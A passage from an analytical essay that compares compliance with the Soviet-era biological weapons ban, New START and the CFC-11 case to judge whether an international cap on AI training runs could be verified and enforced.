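None of the causes that Chayes and Chayes emphasise applies here. The ban was clear, and a government needs no special capacity to refrain from making smallpox weapons. The Soviet government cheated because it valued the weapons and could hide them. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped, and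 its restraint did not reassure Alibek and his colleagues.

A table of compliance rates would still make the treaty look successful, since most of its members never had such a programme.

### New START: two rivals count each other's warheads

New START, which entered into force in February 2011, had no agency or court to supervise it. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both countries met these limits within the seven years the treaty allowed.

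Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, for example, the inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed a weapon. By February 2023 they had completed 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications.

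Downs and colleagues would ask how much New START demanded. In the first data exchange, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, so it was already below both limits. The United States had to make cuts, but from an arsenal larger than it thought it needed. The treaty therefore shows that rivals can verify a limit they are both content with, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept one that made them give up something they wanted to keep.

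Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them restart, saying that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. The United States responded in kind, withholding its own data and notifications as what it called countermeasures.

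Neither the United States nor Russia rushed to build up its forces, but each knew less about the other. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it slightly during parts of 2024. New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

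### Would a training cap have the same advantages?

The cases differ in four ways that seem to matter.

| | CFC-11 in China | Soviet biological weapons | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could other states see a breach? | Yes, though only after several years | Barely, until an insider defected | Yes, while inspections lasted |
| What did the government give up by complying? | Very little | Weapons it valued | Little, at the agreed limits |
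| Could others respond in kind? | Not usefully | Only by making banned weapons | Yes, with data and with warheads |
| Did national officials want to enforce the rule? | Yes | No, they ran the programme | Yes, for as long as their leaders did |

A training run releases no telltale gas like the CFC-11 detected on a Japanese island, and inspectors could easily miss a small hidden cluster. A company that sold a forbidden model would let rivals see what it could do, whereas a government could keep such a model hidden by reserving it for its own use. Commercial cheating is therefore closer in visibility to the CFC-11 case, and secret state projects are closer to Biopreparat.

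The two leading countries would have to give up a lot to comply, which is the main reason to doubt that they would sign. But the treaty could itself reduce part of that sacrifice. If the United States wants larger models chiefly because China might build them, a cap that reliably stopped China would remove much of the motive. Reliable evidence that a rival is complying, which the Soviet scientists never had, would therefore be especially valuable. Such evidence would do less to restrain companies and officials who want the models for profit or for medical research.

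Reciprocity worked fairly well in New START because neither side could gain much by cheating for a few months. A thousand extra warheads would have taken years to build and would not have disarmed the other side. A country that got a few months ahead in AI might gain far more, or its leaders might think so. Other states can still threaten its trade and reputation. Finke argues that reputation would be the great powers' main reason to comply unless they can shut down one another's AI infrastructure. He adds that it is uncertain how much a country with advanced AI would still gain from trade with the rest. If it gained little, the threat of losing that trade would weaken just as the country began to benefit from the breach.

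With the necessary laws in place, national officials could probably act against a company that broke the cap, as officials did in Shandong, but probably not against their own country's armed forces.

### When one breach is too many

A treaty against superintelligence might have to stop every attempt to build it, whereas a treaty that stops 99% of CFC-11 emissions achieves nearly all of its purpose. Suppose ten governments could each hide a dangerous training run, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The compliance rate would be about 99%, but if the governments' decisions were independent, the chance of at least one such run within ten years would be 63%. To bring it below 10%, each government's yearly chance would have to fall to about 0.1%.

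This calculation treats every breach as potentially fatal, which need not be true. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the cap in MIRI's agreement and has not caused a catastrophe. Another training run of that size would be a minor breach, which the parties could handle patiently, as Chayes and Chayes recommend. A run a thousand times over the cap would be more serious, but it would also need far more chips or time, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding it.

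A low cap therefore leaves room for some cheating, but that room shrinks as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap set a hundred times below the dangerous level would lose its whole margin in a little over four years unless the parties lowered it. After that, even perfect compliance would not be enough. According to Chayes and Chayes, members of the international whaling convention fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.
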